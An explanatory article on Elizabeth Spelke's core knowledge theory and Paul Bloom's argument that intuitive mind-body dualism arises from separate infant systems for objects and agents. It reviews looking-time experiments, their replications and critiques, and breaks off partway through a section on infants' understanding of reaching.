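# Core knowledge, theory of mind and the origins of intuitive dualism: the case made by Elizabeth Spelke and Paul Bloom

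## What do Spelke and Bloom claim?

Core knowledge is a theory in developmental psychology about what people know before they have had much chance to learn. Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, has developed it since the late 1970s, largely from experiments with infants. She argues that babies start out with a small number of separate mental systems, each of which deals with one kind of thing, such as objects, places, or beings that act. Paul Bloom, a developmental psychologist then at Yale, used two of these systems to try to explain why so many people think of the mind or soul as distinct from the body, and why most people around the world believe that the soul outlives the body.

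Their combined case comes down to three claims:

1. Infants have a system for representing objects. It treats an object as a body that holds together, keeps other bodies out and goes on existing when nobody can see it.
2. Infants have a separate system for representing agents, meaning beings that cause their own movement and act efficiently towards goals.
3. Because people have both systems, and the two are separate, they find it natural to think of minds as distinct from bodies. Dualist intuitions are a by-product.

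Spelke and many other experimenters supply the evidence for the object and agent systems, and Bloom argues from these systems to dualism. In *Natural-Born Dualists*, Bloom (2004) describes one system for bodies and one for souls, and says that because they are distinct "common-sense dualism emerges as a natural by-product". A reader can accept everything Spelke says about infants and still doubt this. Bloom calls it a reasonable idea that children learn dualism from stories, films, religious teaching and a language in which people talk about "my body" much as they talk about "my car". He also grants that early ideas of bodies and of souls do not by themselves make a child a dualist.

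### Dualism as a doctrine and as an intuition

Substance dualism is the philosophical doctrine that mind and body are two different kinds of thing. René Descartes is its most famous defender. Intuitive dualism, which Bloom usually calls common-sense dualism, is the psychological claim that people spontaneously think of minds as distinct from bodies, whatever they say they believe. Bloom's examples include Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, in which a man wakes up as an insect and readers have no trouble taking the insect to be the same man. He also points to brain scientists who say that thinking about sex "activates" some part of their brain, as if the thought came before the brain activity.

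Bloom thinks that substance dualism is false. Mental life comes from the brain, he says, and if "soul" means something immaterial and immortal, there are no souls. He still expects the dualist intuition to persist in everyone, including himself. His account is about what people find intuitive, so experiments on infants cannot show that souls exist, and the success of neuroscience does not count against the account.

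### What Piaget and the empiricists held

When psychologists began to study infants' minds in the late 1950s and 1960s, most of them thought newborns had senses, a capacity to learn, and little else. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist whose theory dominated the field, drew his conclusions from close observation of his own children. *The Construction of Reality in the Child* (Piaget, 1955) describes the infant's first universe as "mobile and plastic perceptual images centred about personal activity". In Piaget's view, the baby at this stage does not separate things from what she is doing with them. She comes to understand that objects are permanent, and that she is one object among others, only as she acts on the world over her first two years.

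Piaget relied heavily on the way children search. Johnson (2020) recounts in *Object Concept* that infants begin to search actively for a hidden toy at about eight months. After finding the toy in one place, however, they often reach there again even when they have just watched someone hide it in another. Piaget took this "A-not-B error" as a sign that infants still treat the toy as an extension of their own behaviour. Experimenters have replicated the finding hundreds of times and still argue about what it means.

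Empiricism is the view that knowledge comes from experience through general learning. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, trace it to the philosophers John Locke and David Hume, and also find it in psychologists who model the mind as a single neural network. Piaget was not quite an empiricist, since he thought that newborns inherit patterns of action such as sucking and looking, and that children construct their knowledge rather than absorb it. Bloom groups them all as believers in the "blank slate", which is slightly unfair to Piaget, but they did agree that young babies have no notion of what an object is.

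Nativism, the opposing view, holds that some knowledge of particular subjects is built in. Spelke is a restrained nativist. She and Katherine Kinzler also reject the idea, common in evolutionary psychology, that the mind consists of hundreds or thousands of special-purpose devices. They argue for a few systems, on which children build everything else.

### What makes a system "core"

In *What Babies Know*, Spelke (2022) defines a core system as lying between perception and belief. Like perception, it works from very early in life, automatically and without awareness, whenever someone attends to the right kind of thing. Like belief, it deals with properties nobody can directly see, such as the solidity of an object one has not touched, the direction of a place out of view, or an actor's intentions.

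Each system covers only one domain. The object system represents inanimate bodies that move only on contact, so it cannot capture the behaviour of an animal, which starts moving by itself and reacts to things at a distance. The systems are also ancient. Humans share some of them with fish, whose line separated from ours some 500 million years ago. Explicit beliefs do not alter the systems. Adults believe that the earth goes round the sun with nothing touching it, but on Spelke's account their object system still works on the principle that inanimate things change their motion only on contact.

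Spelke admits that ordinary words describe what babies know poorly. When she told her colleague Henry Gleitman in 1978 that babies perceive objects, he replied that at best they see "schmobjects", because they know almost nothing about chairs, cups or cars. She thinks he was right, and asks her readers to add the "schm" themselves. The same caution applies to "agent", and even more to Bloom's "soul".

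To find out whether babies, monkeys and adults use the same system, and not different ones that give similar answers, Spelke looks for shared weaknesses, which she calls signature limits. Shared limits are better evidence of a common system than shared successes, since different systems can succeed at the same task. Infants can keep track of only about three objects at once, and adult monkeys only four. Human adults can follow only three or four moving objects at once. The same is true of the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language reportedly has no number words beyond "two".

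Spelke thinks these properties belong together. In *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024), she argues that a system that has lasted through hundreds of millions of years must have served animals in very different surroundings, so its content has to be abstract. Content that abstract will be as useful to an adult as to a baby. The system could hardly have lasted so long if newer parts of the brain had been able to switch it off, so it should run automatically and beyond conscious control. She concludes that a system with some of these properties is *likely* to have them all, and she uses this argument from plausibility to extend the idea from the systems with the best evidence to others with less.

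### A model case: finding one's bearings in a room

The core system for places is among the best studied, and the classic experiment on it was first done with rats. In the 1980s the psychologist Ken Cheng let rats find food in a closed rectangular box, disoriented them by carrying them around in a closed container, and put them back to search again. Brightness, patterns and smells clearly marked the right corner, but the rats went to the diagonally opposite corner about as often. Both corners have the long wall on the same side of the short wall, so an animal that goes only by the shape of the box cannot tell them apart. Rats readily use colours and smells for other tasks. Cheng concluded that a disoriented animal recovers its bearings with a "geometric module" that takes in only shape.

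Spelke and Linda Hermer tried the same thing with toddlers to find out why people navigate so much more flexibly than rats. For *Modularity and development* (1996), they built a white fabric room of about 1.9 by 1.2 metres with an identical red panel in each corner, and in one condition they covered a short wall in bright blue. They tested sixteen children between 18 and 24 months old. A parent hid a toy behind one of the panels, picked the child up, covered the child's eyes, turned around with the child at least four times and put the child down to search.

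In the all-white room the children favoured the correct corner and its twin, as expected if they were using the room's shape. The blue wall distinguished the two corners, but it made no difference. On the first trial with it, six children went to the correct corner, seven to the twin and three to a corner of the wrong shape. Of the 48 searches over the first three trials, 40 were at the two corners of the right shape, but only 15 of those were at the correct one. The children did not improve with practice, although they found the toy or saw where it was every time. In a further experiment, playing peekaboo with the blue cloth beforehand did not help either.

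Adults did use the wall. On the first trial with it, 14 out of 16 went straight to the correct corner, and afterwards all of them did. When Hermer and Spelke asked twelve of them how they had decided, all twelve mentioned the blue wall. For the white room, only one mentioned its shape unprompted, and one more did after further questions. Many thought they had picked among the four corners at random, but a system they were unaware of had led them to search almost entirely at the two that fitted the room's shape.

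The result has not held up in its simplest form. Other researchers found that children use the coloured wall in a room of roughly 2.4 by 3.7 metres, about four times the floor area of the original room. Nardini and colleagues (2008) got 18- to 24-month-olds to use wall colours even in a small space, after changing a design that they thought favoured geometry. The psychologist Nora Newcombe offers a rival explanation, the adaptive combination theory, in which children weigh every cue by how noticeable it is and how reliable it has been. On this view, they usually rely most on the layout of the walls because walls are large and don't move.

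Lee and Spelke (2010), in *A modular geometric mechanism for reorientation in children*, argue that two processes are at work. One recovers the child's bearings from the shape of her surroundings. The other uses a coloured wall or a distinctive object as a beacon, which she can follow to the toy without working out which way she is facing. Trained rats seem to do the same. They head for one of the two corners with the right shape, check its markings only when they get there, and turn back if the markings are wrong. Rearing experiments also suggest two processes. Chicks and fish raised in round enclosures used the shape of a rectangular one as skilfully as those raised in rectangular ones, but experience did change how much fish relied on landmarks.

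The adaptive combination theory also implies that children should rely less on geometry when it is hard to notice. In an experiment from *Spontaneous Reorientation Is Guided by Perceived Surface Distance, Not by Image Matching*, sixteen three-year-olds searched a nearly square enclosure, with sides in the ratio of 8 to 9. They chose corners of the right shape 66 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The margin is modest and the group small, but the result is hard to explain if only conspicuous cues count. The claim that toddlers cannot use colour no longer stands, but the narrower claim that the shape of the surroundings has a special role in recovering one's bearings is still fairly well supported.

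Bloom needs something similar to be true of bodies and minds, with two systems that run side by side and do not merge on their own. The navigation case gives him a precedent but also a problem. Adults easily combine shape and colour ("the corner just to the left of the blue wall"), and Spelke thinks language gives us much of our ability to combine the outputs of different core systems. So two systems that start out separate in infancy need not leave adults with a divided view of what a person is.

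### From four systems to six

In 2007 Spelke and Kinzler described four core systems, for objects, agents, number and space, and suggested there might be a fifth for social partners. By 2022 Spelke was describing six core systems.

| System | What it represents | In 2007 | In 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Distances and directions of the surfaces one moves among | Core system | Well established |
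| Objects | Solid, cohesive, lasting bodies that move on contact | Core system | Well established |
| Number | The approximate size of sets | Core system | Well established |
| Forms | Shapes and uses of things that grow, above all plants | Absent | Hypothesis |
| Agents | Beings that cause their own movement and act efficiently towards goals | Core system | Hypothesis |
| Social beings | Beings who engage with one another and share experiences | Possible fifth, about group membership | Hypothesis |

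The last two rows matter directly for Bloom's argument. Spelke calls the systems for places, objects and number the simplest and best understood. She presents those for forms, agents and social beings as hypotheses, which she reaches using the methods and findings from the first three. So she considers one of the two systems Bloom relies on well established and the other a proposal, though one that many experiments support.

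Spelke's account of the social system has also changed. In 2007 the system was about telling "us" from "them". The evidence included six-month-olds who looked longer at a woman who had spoken to them in their native language, and one-year-olds in Boston who preferred a snack offered by an English speaker to one offered by a French speaker. In the later version, the system is about attention and emotion that people share. Spelke also divides the infant's understanding of people in two in this version. Infants can see people as agents, who act on objects to get what they want, or as social beings, who look at, imitate and comfort one another. She thinks that a young infant can see a person's movement in either way but not in both at once, and that infants combine the two only at about ten months.

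The system for souls that Bloom described in 2004 covered babies' understanding of goals as well as of emotions and social life. Spelke now divides this understanding between two core systems. Neither amounts to a theory of mind (also called mindreading), which is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by mental states such as goals, desires and beliefs. In her account, children begin to work out what words mean at around their first birthday, and that is when they first grasp mental states as experiences that are *about* something. If that is right, the notion of a mind that dualism requires is partly one that children build from the core systems.

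### How a looking-time experiment works

Babies cannot say what they expect, and for months they can barely reach for things, so researchers measure how long they look. Robert Fantz found in the 1960s that infants lose interest in a sight that keeps repeating and regain it when something new appears. This loss of interest is called habituation. Habituation alone lets researchers test what infants can tell apart. They show an infant one picture until she looks at it less, then show it alongside a second. If she looks longer at the second, she can distinguish them.

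Violation of expectation is a method that borrows this measure to find out what infants expect. Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues introduced it in 1985 to test Piaget, since a baby might fail to search for a hidden object only because she cannot yet manage the search. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, illustrate the usual steps with a ball on a platform:

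1. The infant watches the ball roll along a platform that supports it. An observer times her looking. The trial ends when she looks away for a set period, typically two seconds, or when a fixed maximum runs out.
2. The experimenter repeats the event, either until looking drops to a level chosen in advance or for a fixed number of trials.
3. The infant then sees two test events, with half of the group seeing them in the opposite order. In the expected event the ball rolls along a new path on a new platform. In the unexpected event it follows that same new path, but the platform is too short and the ball ends up hovering in midair.
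4. The experimenter compares the two looking times. Both events look new, so novelty alone should not favour either. If infants look longer at the hovering ball, the experimenter infers that they expected an unsupported ball to fall.

A single comparison of this kind proves little, because infants might like the look of one event better. Much depends on the control conditions, as Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) explain in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*. In one experiment, infants of four and a half months looked longer when a hand let go of a box in midair and the box stayed there. When the hand kept hold of the box in the same position, the difference in looking time disappeared. These infants had no habituation trials. A habituation test must first make one event familiar, whereas a violation test relies on knowledge the infant already has.

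In another control, some infants got a hint. Infants of five and a half months saw a tall toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a window and fail to appear in the window. They looked longer at this than at a rabbit too short to show. Other infants first saw two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, and did not look longer at the tall-rabbit event, presumably because one rabbit could have stopped behind the screen while the other came out. The test events were identical for both groups, so their appearance can't easily explain the difference.

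Stahl and Kibbe (2022), who defend the method, note that it has supported thousands of studies, while Paulus (2022) thinks its assumptions are so doubtful that the field should give it up. A common objection is that "surprise" is only a reaction to visual change. Kunin and colleagues tested this by pooling 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and about 1.7 seconds longer at a new but expected event than at the last familiar one. Both effects are small in standard units (0.29 and 0.24). Habituating infants beforehand increased the response to visual novelty but not the response to the unexpected, and only the response to the unexpected was weaker in older infants. We would not expect these differences if both responses were a single reaction to visual change. The figure for surprise may still be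 too high, because one of two tests for publication bias found signs that imprecise studies with small or negative effects were missing.

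## What do infants expect of objects?

By the early 1990s Spelke had listed the expectations that infants reveal in experiments of this kind. In *Initial knowledge* (1994), she reduced the list to three principles, each of which rules out two kinds of event.

| Principle | What it says | Events it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | A moving object stays connected and keeps its boundaries | An object comes apart; two objects merge |
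| Continuity | An object traces exactly one connected path through space and time | An object jumps from one place to another; two objects occupy the same place at once |
| Contact | Objects affect each other's motion if and only if they touch | One object moves another from a distance; two objects collide and nothing happens |

Solidity, often named separately, is the part of the continuity principle under which two objects cannot be in the same place at the same time. Babies look longer at events that violate these principles, though nobody supposes that babies could state the principles. Whether babies apply them to people is a separate question.

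### A rod behind a block

We rarely see the whole of an object, yet adults who look at a cat behind a fence see one cat. Gestalt psychologists thought this was because the mind, from the start, groups what it sees into the simplest and most regular shapes. Piaget, in contrast, thought that a young baby sees only a patchwork of visible surfaces. Kellman and Spelke (1983) tested these two views in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*.

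Their first experiment tested 32 infants, who averaged just under four months old. Sixteen watched a black wooden rod, 53 centimetres long and slightly tilted, slide from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. The other sixteen saw the top of the rod slide while the bottom stood still, which adults do not see as a single rod. Each infant watched until her looking had fallen to half its original level. The experimenters then removed the block and showed her, in turn, a complete rod and a rod with a ten-centimetre gap where the block had been. A baby who had perceived one connected rod should find the broken one new.

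The infants who had watched the whole rod move looked at the broken rod for 32.2 seconds longer than they had looked on the last trial with the block, but at the complete rod for only 0.6 seconds longer. In the comparison group the increases were 7.9 and 8.2 seconds, so infants did not simply prefer the broken rod. Almost all of the difference came from the first pair of test trials. For half of the infants, Kellman and Spelke had put two separate pieces behind the block instead of a single rod, so the infants could judge only from the visible ends.

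When the rod stood still, the effect vanished. The two ends still lined up and had the same colour and texture, but 16 infants who had seen the stationary rod behind the block recovered interest about equally in the complete rod (3.5 seconds) and the broken one (4.6 seconds). Infants could tell the two apart, because those who had first seen a complete rod in front of the block recovered by 8.9 seconds for the broken rod and not at all for the complete one. A partly hidden triangle produced no better result, despite its regular shape. These findings count against the Gestalt account. They don't support Piaget's either, since a further experiment suggested that infants do see a stationary rod as continuing behind the block in some indefinite way. Kellman and Spelke compare this to an adult's sense that the world continues behind her own head but has no particular shape there.

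Infants, then, connect the ends of the rod because the ends move together. Spelke adds that they also do so when the rod moves only towards and away from them, and even when their chair moves in step with the rod, so that the rod's image stays in the same part of their view. The babies are responding to the rod's movement through the room, and movement of its image across the retina is neither necessary nor enough for them to connect the ends.

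The rod experiment supports one side of cohesion, that surfaces which move together belong to one body. Evidence for the other side, that a body holds together, comes from how infants respond to things that break apart. Scholl (2024), in *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge*, cites experiments in which infants who could keep track of a quantity of food lost track of it as soon as a single cracker broke in two. Many of infants' expectations about objects also don't extend to non-solid substances.

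### Hidden things in the way

The rotating-screen experiment that launched the violation-of-expectation method tests two ideas at once. If a baby is surprised to see one thing pass through another, hidden thing, she must expect solid things to stop one another and be taking account of something she can't see. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, tested 21 infants with an average age of five months and twelve days.

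The infants first watched a wooden screen, hinged to the floor like a drawbridge, swing back and forth through 180 degrees. They lost interest after about seven trials on average. The experimenters then stood a yellow box with red stars behind the screen, which hid the box as it rose. In the possible event, the screen swung through 120 degrees until it reached the box, then swung back. In the impossible event, it continued to the floor as if the box were not there, then swung back to reveal the box intact. The experimenters created this illusion with two chambers, identical except for the box, on either side of a one-way mirror. They switched the lights to change which chamber the infants saw.

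The infants had already seen the full swing many times, so a baby who had forgotten about the box should have looked longer at the shorter swing, which was new. The infants instead looked longer at the full swing, in all three pairs of trials and whichever event came first (p = 0.0004). In a control experiment with 22 other infants, the box stood to one side, out of the screen's path, and the infants showed no overall preference (p = 0.42). On the first pair of trials, however, those who saw the full swing first did look longer at it, even though the box did not block it.

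Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that babies keep hidden objects in mind some months before they can pass Piaget's search test. They argued that babies fail the test because searching takes two coordinated actions, such as lifting a cloth and then grasping the toy under it, and babies cannot combine actions in this way until about nine months. In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) later found the effect at four and a half months, but at three and a half months only in infants who habituated quickly.

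In *Origins of knowledge*, Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1992) showed four-month-old infants a ball dropping behind a screen, then removed the screen to reveal the ball on the floor. Once the infants were used to this, the experimenters put a shelf in the ball's path. After the next drop, the ball appeared either on the shelf, a new but possible position, or in its old place on the floor, which it could have reached only by passing through the shelf. The infants looked longer when the ball was on the floor. Infants of two and a half months also looked longer when a ball rolled towards a barrier and turned up on the far side. Other infants saw the same final scenes after events in which nothing odd had happened, and this control ruled out a simple preference for the look of a ball under a shelf.

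The other half of continuity is that objects do not jump from one place to another. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, using two narrow screens with a gap between them. Something went behind one screen and something came out from behind the other, but nothing crossed the gap. Adults conclude that there must be two objects. Four-month-olds apparently do too, since they looked longer when the experimenters removed the screens and showed only one.

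### Pushing, and the trouble with shadows

The evidence that infants expect objects to move each other by contact goes back to an experiment William Ball ran in 1973. Infants saw one object slide behind a screen. A second object, half hidden at the other end of the screen, then began to move in the same direction, so any collision was out of sight. After habituation, Ball removed the screen and showed two versions of the event. In one, the first object hit the second. In the other, the first stopped short and the second moved anyway. Infants who had watched the partly hidden event looked longer at the version without contact than infants who had not. Spelke reports a successful replication in 1993, and other displays have given the same result with babies as young as three months.

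The most telling evidence for the contact principle is a mistake infants make about shadows. A ball's shadow follows the ball, even when it falls on a box. Van de Walle (1998) found that infants looked longer when the shadow behaved in this natural way, moving with the ball or staying put while the box beneath it moved, than when it moved with the box. They seem to have expected the shadow to stick to whatever it touched, as a material object would. Babies only ever see shadows that behave naturally, so it is hard to see how familiarity with shadows could have taught them to expect the opposite.

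### One doll and another doll

Infants can also keep more than one hidden object in mind. In Karen Wynn's 1992 study, which Bremner (2017) recounts, five-month-olds saw a doll on a stage. A screen came up in front of it, and a hand put a second doll behind the screen. When the screen came away, the infants saw either one doll or two. Other infants saw two dolls, then watched the hand take one away. Both groups saw the same two displays, and each group looked longer at the wrong one, which was one doll after 1 + 1 and two dolls after 2 − 1.

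The statistical evidence is less impressive than the idea. Replication Index's *Baby Einstein* (2019) points out that both original results only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.046 and p = 0.047), and the second passed only on a one-tailed test, which halves the p-value. Christodoulou, Lac and Moore (2017), in *Babies and Math*, pooled twelve studies that repeated or extended the experiment and found a modest effect in the expected direction (0.34 in standard units). Their five tests for publication bias gave mixed results, and they thought a moderate bias probable but not large enough to eliminate the effect. Replication Index considers the pooled figure inflated. Some findings are also odd, such as the difference between boys and girls in Moore and Cocas's (2006) conceptual replication.

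Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks argued that a preference for familiar displays might account for part of the pattern, since the infants in each group looked longer at the display they had seen at the start (one doll in the addition, two in the subtraction). Carey (2002), in *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants*, accepted that this was a serious challenge, but noted that it would be just as much of a problem for the main alternative to Wynn's reading. She responded with a list of replications, some of which go beyond the original design. Uller, in *What representations might underlie infant numerical knowledge*, describes infants who saw 1 + 1 and looked longer at both one object and three objects than at two. A preference for the starting display can't explain the longer looks at three, though babies may also just look longer when there is more to look at.

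Even if the effect is real, infants may not be doing arithmetic. Wynn thought that infants represent numbers as such. Uller describes the open question as whether they have symbols for whole numbers at all. A baby could instead keep a separate mental marker for each doll and notice when a marker has no matching doll. Spelke attributes exact awareness of very small numbers to the object system, which has a limit of about three, and larger, less exact quantities to the number system. On that reading, Wynn's study belongs in this section on objects, as evidence that babies can represent two hidden things as continuing to exist.

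### What the principles leave out

Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a large screen. A toy duck and a child's shoe came out one at a time from opposite sides and went back, over and over. Any adult would say that there were two things behind the screen. But when the screen came away, the infants were no more surprised to find one object than two. They had noticed that the duck and the shoe were different, because during the first part of the experiment they looked longer at a duck and a shoe than at two identical shoes.

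In the experiment with the two screens, four-month-olds infer two objects when nothing appears in the gap, yet ten-month-olds do not infer two objects from seeing a duck and then a shoe. The object system seems to track a body along its path and to make very little use of what kind of thing it is. Older infants do use the difference between kinds, so some other ability must develop later. This limit is a good reason to take Gleitman's "schmobjects" seriously, because a duck that turns into a shoe behind a screen does not obviously violate any expectation of a baby who relies on the object system alone.

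The evidence on gravity is less clear. Bloom writes that babies expect unsupported objects to fall. He is right about the simplest case, in which a hand lets go of a box in midair, but the evidence for other cases is weaker. When Spelke and her colleagues let a ball fall behind a screen and then revealed it hanging in midair, four-month-olds looked no longer than when it had landed on a surface. Perhaps the results differ because the infants who were shown the box saw both the release and the result, while those who were shown the ball had to work out what it had done out of sight.

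Kim and Spelke (1992), in *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion*, kept the objects in view. For example, infants saw a ball speed up as it rolled down a ramp, and then saw it roll up the ramp, either slowing down as it should or speeding up. Seven-month-olds looked longer at the unnatural motion, but five-month-olds did not. In a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, Spelke recalls that her group then tried an easier test, releasing a ball at the top or the bottom of a ramp, and that five-month-olds failed that as well.

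Infants are also late to expect inertia, the rule that objects keep moving smoothly unless something gets in the way. In *Early knowledge of object motion*, Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994) compared it with continuity. Infants of six and ten months expected a hidden ball to follow a connected, unobstructed path. Infants of four and six months showed no sign of expecting a smooth path, and the expectation was only beginning to appear at eight and ten months.

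Spelke had not predicted this. Babies see things fall and roll all day, but objects disappear from view every time a baby moves her eyes, so continuity ought to be harder to learn. Her explanation is that the early principles are the ones without exceptions. Balloons float, and a ball on a carpet soon stops, but no solid thing ever gets from one place to another without passing through the space between. The explanation fits the results well, but she devised it to fit them after the babies had failed.

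### A physics engine, and the end of an earlier theory

In 1988 Spelke thought that infants represent objects by ordinary reasoning. She held that people perceive only surfaces and must use thought to organize them into objects. On this view, people come to know where an object begins and ends in much the same way as they come to know its market value.

Research on adult vision convinced Spelke that her old proposal was wrong. In a typical experiment, adults try to track several moving items on a screen. Scholl's laboratory found that their success depends on the kind of item as well as the number. Adults have trouble tracking things that pour from place to place like a liquid, and they are worse at tracking an item that splits in two. The same violations of cohesion confuse infants. Yet adults have no trouble thinking about liquids or broken biscuits, and if tracking were a form of reasoning,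 it should not fail where reasoning succeeds. Spelke now says that adults go on using the infant system without being aware of it.

Spelke favours an account of how this system works suggested by Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who build computational models of the mind. They compare the object system to a physics engine, the part of a video game's software that works out how things move and collide. The engine keeps a rough description of each object's size, shape, mass, position and motion, and repeatedly uses simplified Newtonian rules to calculate where everything will be a moment later. A baby with something like this in her head could run it forwards to keep track of a ball behind a screen, or in reverse to infer which hidden weights or positions would best explain what she has just seen. Vision would resemble the *graphics* engine, which draws the scene from a particular viewpoint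 using rules about light and surfaces instead of collisions.

The game-engine model makes sense of the duck and the shoe, because an engine that represents objects as rough bodies has little need for details of their shape. It fits the findings on inertia much less well. A program that moves each object according to its current speed and direction has inertia built in, but four-month-olds don't seem to expect inertia. The infant's engine may start with fewer rules than a game designer would give it. But then the explanation depends mostly on which rules it starts with, and we can't learn that from the comparison with video games.

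Scholl has a different reservation. Physics engines can take in any sort of knowledge, such as that red blocks are heavier than blue ones in a particular game, but the system that tracks objects appears to be closed to such information. He would rather place core knowledge of objects in vision itself, or at least root it there, and he disputes Spelke's reasons for not doing so. Spelke argues, for example, that the representations last too long to be perceptual, and Scholl replies that visual records of an object can survive interruptions of eight seconds or more. He admits that nobody has shown that vision alone detects helping and hindering, which infants seem to notice. Spelke concedes that there is some truth in his view. On either account, adults still use the object system without noticing, which is what Bloom needs at this stage.

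### Do long looks mean surprise?

All the evidence so far, apart from the work with adults, depends on how long babies look. In the late 1990s several psychologists argued that researchers were reading far too much into these looking times. Marshall Haith made the general argument that researchers should rule out simpler explanations, such as a fading sensory trace of an object that has just gone out of sight, before crediting a baby with beliefs about hidden objects.

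Babies often prefer a sight until they have got used to it, and only then turn to something new. In the original rotating-screen study, infants moved on to the test once their looking had fallen by half, which may have been too soon. If so, they may have kept watching the full swing because it was familiar, and not because of the box. In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) habituated 36 infants to one of three events: a full swing with no block, a short swing that stopped at a block, or a full swing that seemed to go through a block. They then showed every infant all three events, plus a short swing with no block. If infants are surprised by the impossible swing through the block, they should look at it for longer whatever they saw beforehand. Instead, they found that looking depended on what was novel or familiar to each group.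 Cara Cashon and Leslie Cohen reached a similar conclusion with eight-month-olds.

The 1985 study already contained part of the answer. Infants in its control experiment had seen the full swing just as often, and they also had a box to look at, but it was not in the way. If familiarity explained the longer looking, they should have looked longer at the full swing too, and overall they did not. But those who saw the full swing first did look longer at it initially. Something other than impossibility was holding their attention, so the critics had a point about this display even if they were wrong about the method. The falling-ball experiments are harder to dismiss because their control infants saw the same final scenes. The pooled data in the previous section also suggest that surprise and visual novelty have separate effects.

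The argument has resumed in recent years. Paulus mainly disputes the assumption that when a baby looks longer at one of two displays, the baby found it less expected. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon point to the control conditions, such as the hint about the two rabbits. A critic who attributes such results to familiarity needs a different explanation for each one. This is a good defence of the method in general, but it gives much less support to any single experiment that nobody has repeated.

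Some experiments also do not replicate well. In *Infants' Detection of Path Obstruction*, Bremner used an eye tracker to record where 47 four-month-olds looked. The infants saw a ball roll behind a screen and then saw it at rest by an end wall. For the test, the experimenters put a second wall in the ball's path. Spelke's group had found an effect at two and a half months with a very similar set-up, but Bremner found no evidence that these older infants were aware of the obstruction.

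Spelke acknowledges that infants have failed with videotaped events where they succeed with real ones. Kim and Spelke used videotape for their gravity experiments, so the five-month-olds who failed might have done better with a real ramp. Kim and Spelke tested for this problem and found that infants of that age connect downward motion on tape with downward motion in front of them. It is still too easy to blame the tape only when a result counts against a principle one favours. Avoiding this requires testing the same event both live and on tape, with enough infants.

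Results from older children pose a different problem. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, adapted the looking experiments into search games for 153 two-year-olds. They dropped a ball into an apparatus where a hidden shelf would stop it, and asked the children to find it. The children failed to search in the right place. They also took no account of shelves that the experimenters added or removed before dropping a toy behind a screen. Clumsiness can't explain these failures as it can a five-month-old's, because two-year-olds can reach for toys.

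Spelke's group had already found a gap between looking and acting in much younger babies. Infants follow a moving object with their eyes, and reach for it, as if it will carry on smoothly, but they do not search for it as if it must keep to a connected path. Their actions therefore fit inertia before continuity, the reverse of the order found in their looking times. A difference between the tasks may reconcile the two-year-olds' results with the infants'. A baby in a looking experiment sees the ball in an impossible place and only has to register that something is wrong, while a child who has to find the ball must work out where it went before anyone shows her. Infants may well manage the first without the second, in which case "expect" slightly overstates what they do.

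## What do infants expect of people and other agents?

A ball moves when something hits it, but a woman can cross a room because she wants a cup of tea, without anything hitting her. An observer cannot work out where she is going from the principles of cohesion, continuity and contact. Spelke thinks infants rely on the agent system for that. Most of the evidence again comes from how long babies look, so the same cautions apply.

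### Reaching for a toy

Amanda Woodward ran the best-known experiment on infants' understanding of goals in 1998. Infants watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys, say a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right, until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. The person now reached either to the same side as before, grasping the other toy, or to the other side, for the same toy as before.

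A baby who had noticed only the arm's movement should find the new direction more interesting. As Woo (2023) summarizes in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, six- and nine-month-olds instead looked longer when the person reached to the old place for a different toy. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern. Woodward also checked that the difference was not due to how the hand covered part of each toy.

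Her most useful control was to replace the person with an object. Nine-month-olds did not show the pattern when a rod about the size of an arm touched the toy, and six-month-olds did not show it when an inanimate device with "fingers" moved to grasp the toy. So infants draw different conclusions when a hand and a tool do much the same thing, as we would expect if they have one system for agents and another for objects.

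Three-month-olds do not share adults' assumptions that a person who reaches out wants an object and that a person who walks is heading for a place, but they learn quickly. In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024), Spelke cites a study in which infants of that age learned equally easily that a person was reaching for an object or for a place, depending on what the experimenters showed them. On her account, the agent system supplies the idea that actions have goals, and infants learn from experience which goals people tend to have.

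### The shortest way there

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested whether infants attribute goals to agents. They argued that an infant who does so should expect an agent in a new situation to choose the most sensible means to the same goal.

In one study, one-year-olds watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger one. The experimenters then removed the barrier, and the circle either jumped as before or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it many times. Infants who had first watched the same jumps with the barrier out of the circle's way did not look longer at the jump. A circle doesn't look human, so the infants must have been relying on how it moved.

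Liu and Spelke (2017) point out a weakness in the control condition. Infants who watch a character jump for no reason may decide that it is irrational and stop making predictions about it. They may also find it harder to learn how the height of the jump relates to the height of the barrier. Liu and Spelke found that six-month-olds expect an agent to move in a straight line when the way is clear and to take the least curved path round anything in its way. This suggests that infants compare how efficient different routes are, rather than only noticing whether there is a reason for a detour.

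### Before babies can reach

Perhaps babies understand reaching because they have started to do it. They begin to reach for and pick up objects at about four to five months, and their progress predicts how well they understand other people's reaching. The most striking support comes from "sticky mittens", Velcro-covered mittens that let three-month-olds pick up soft toys by batting at them. In *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants* (2013), Skerry, Carey and Spelke gave infants a few minutes with such mittens and then showed them a person reaching over a barrier. After the barrier was removed, the trained infants looked longer at the roundabout reach than at a direct one, while untrained infants looked equally at both.

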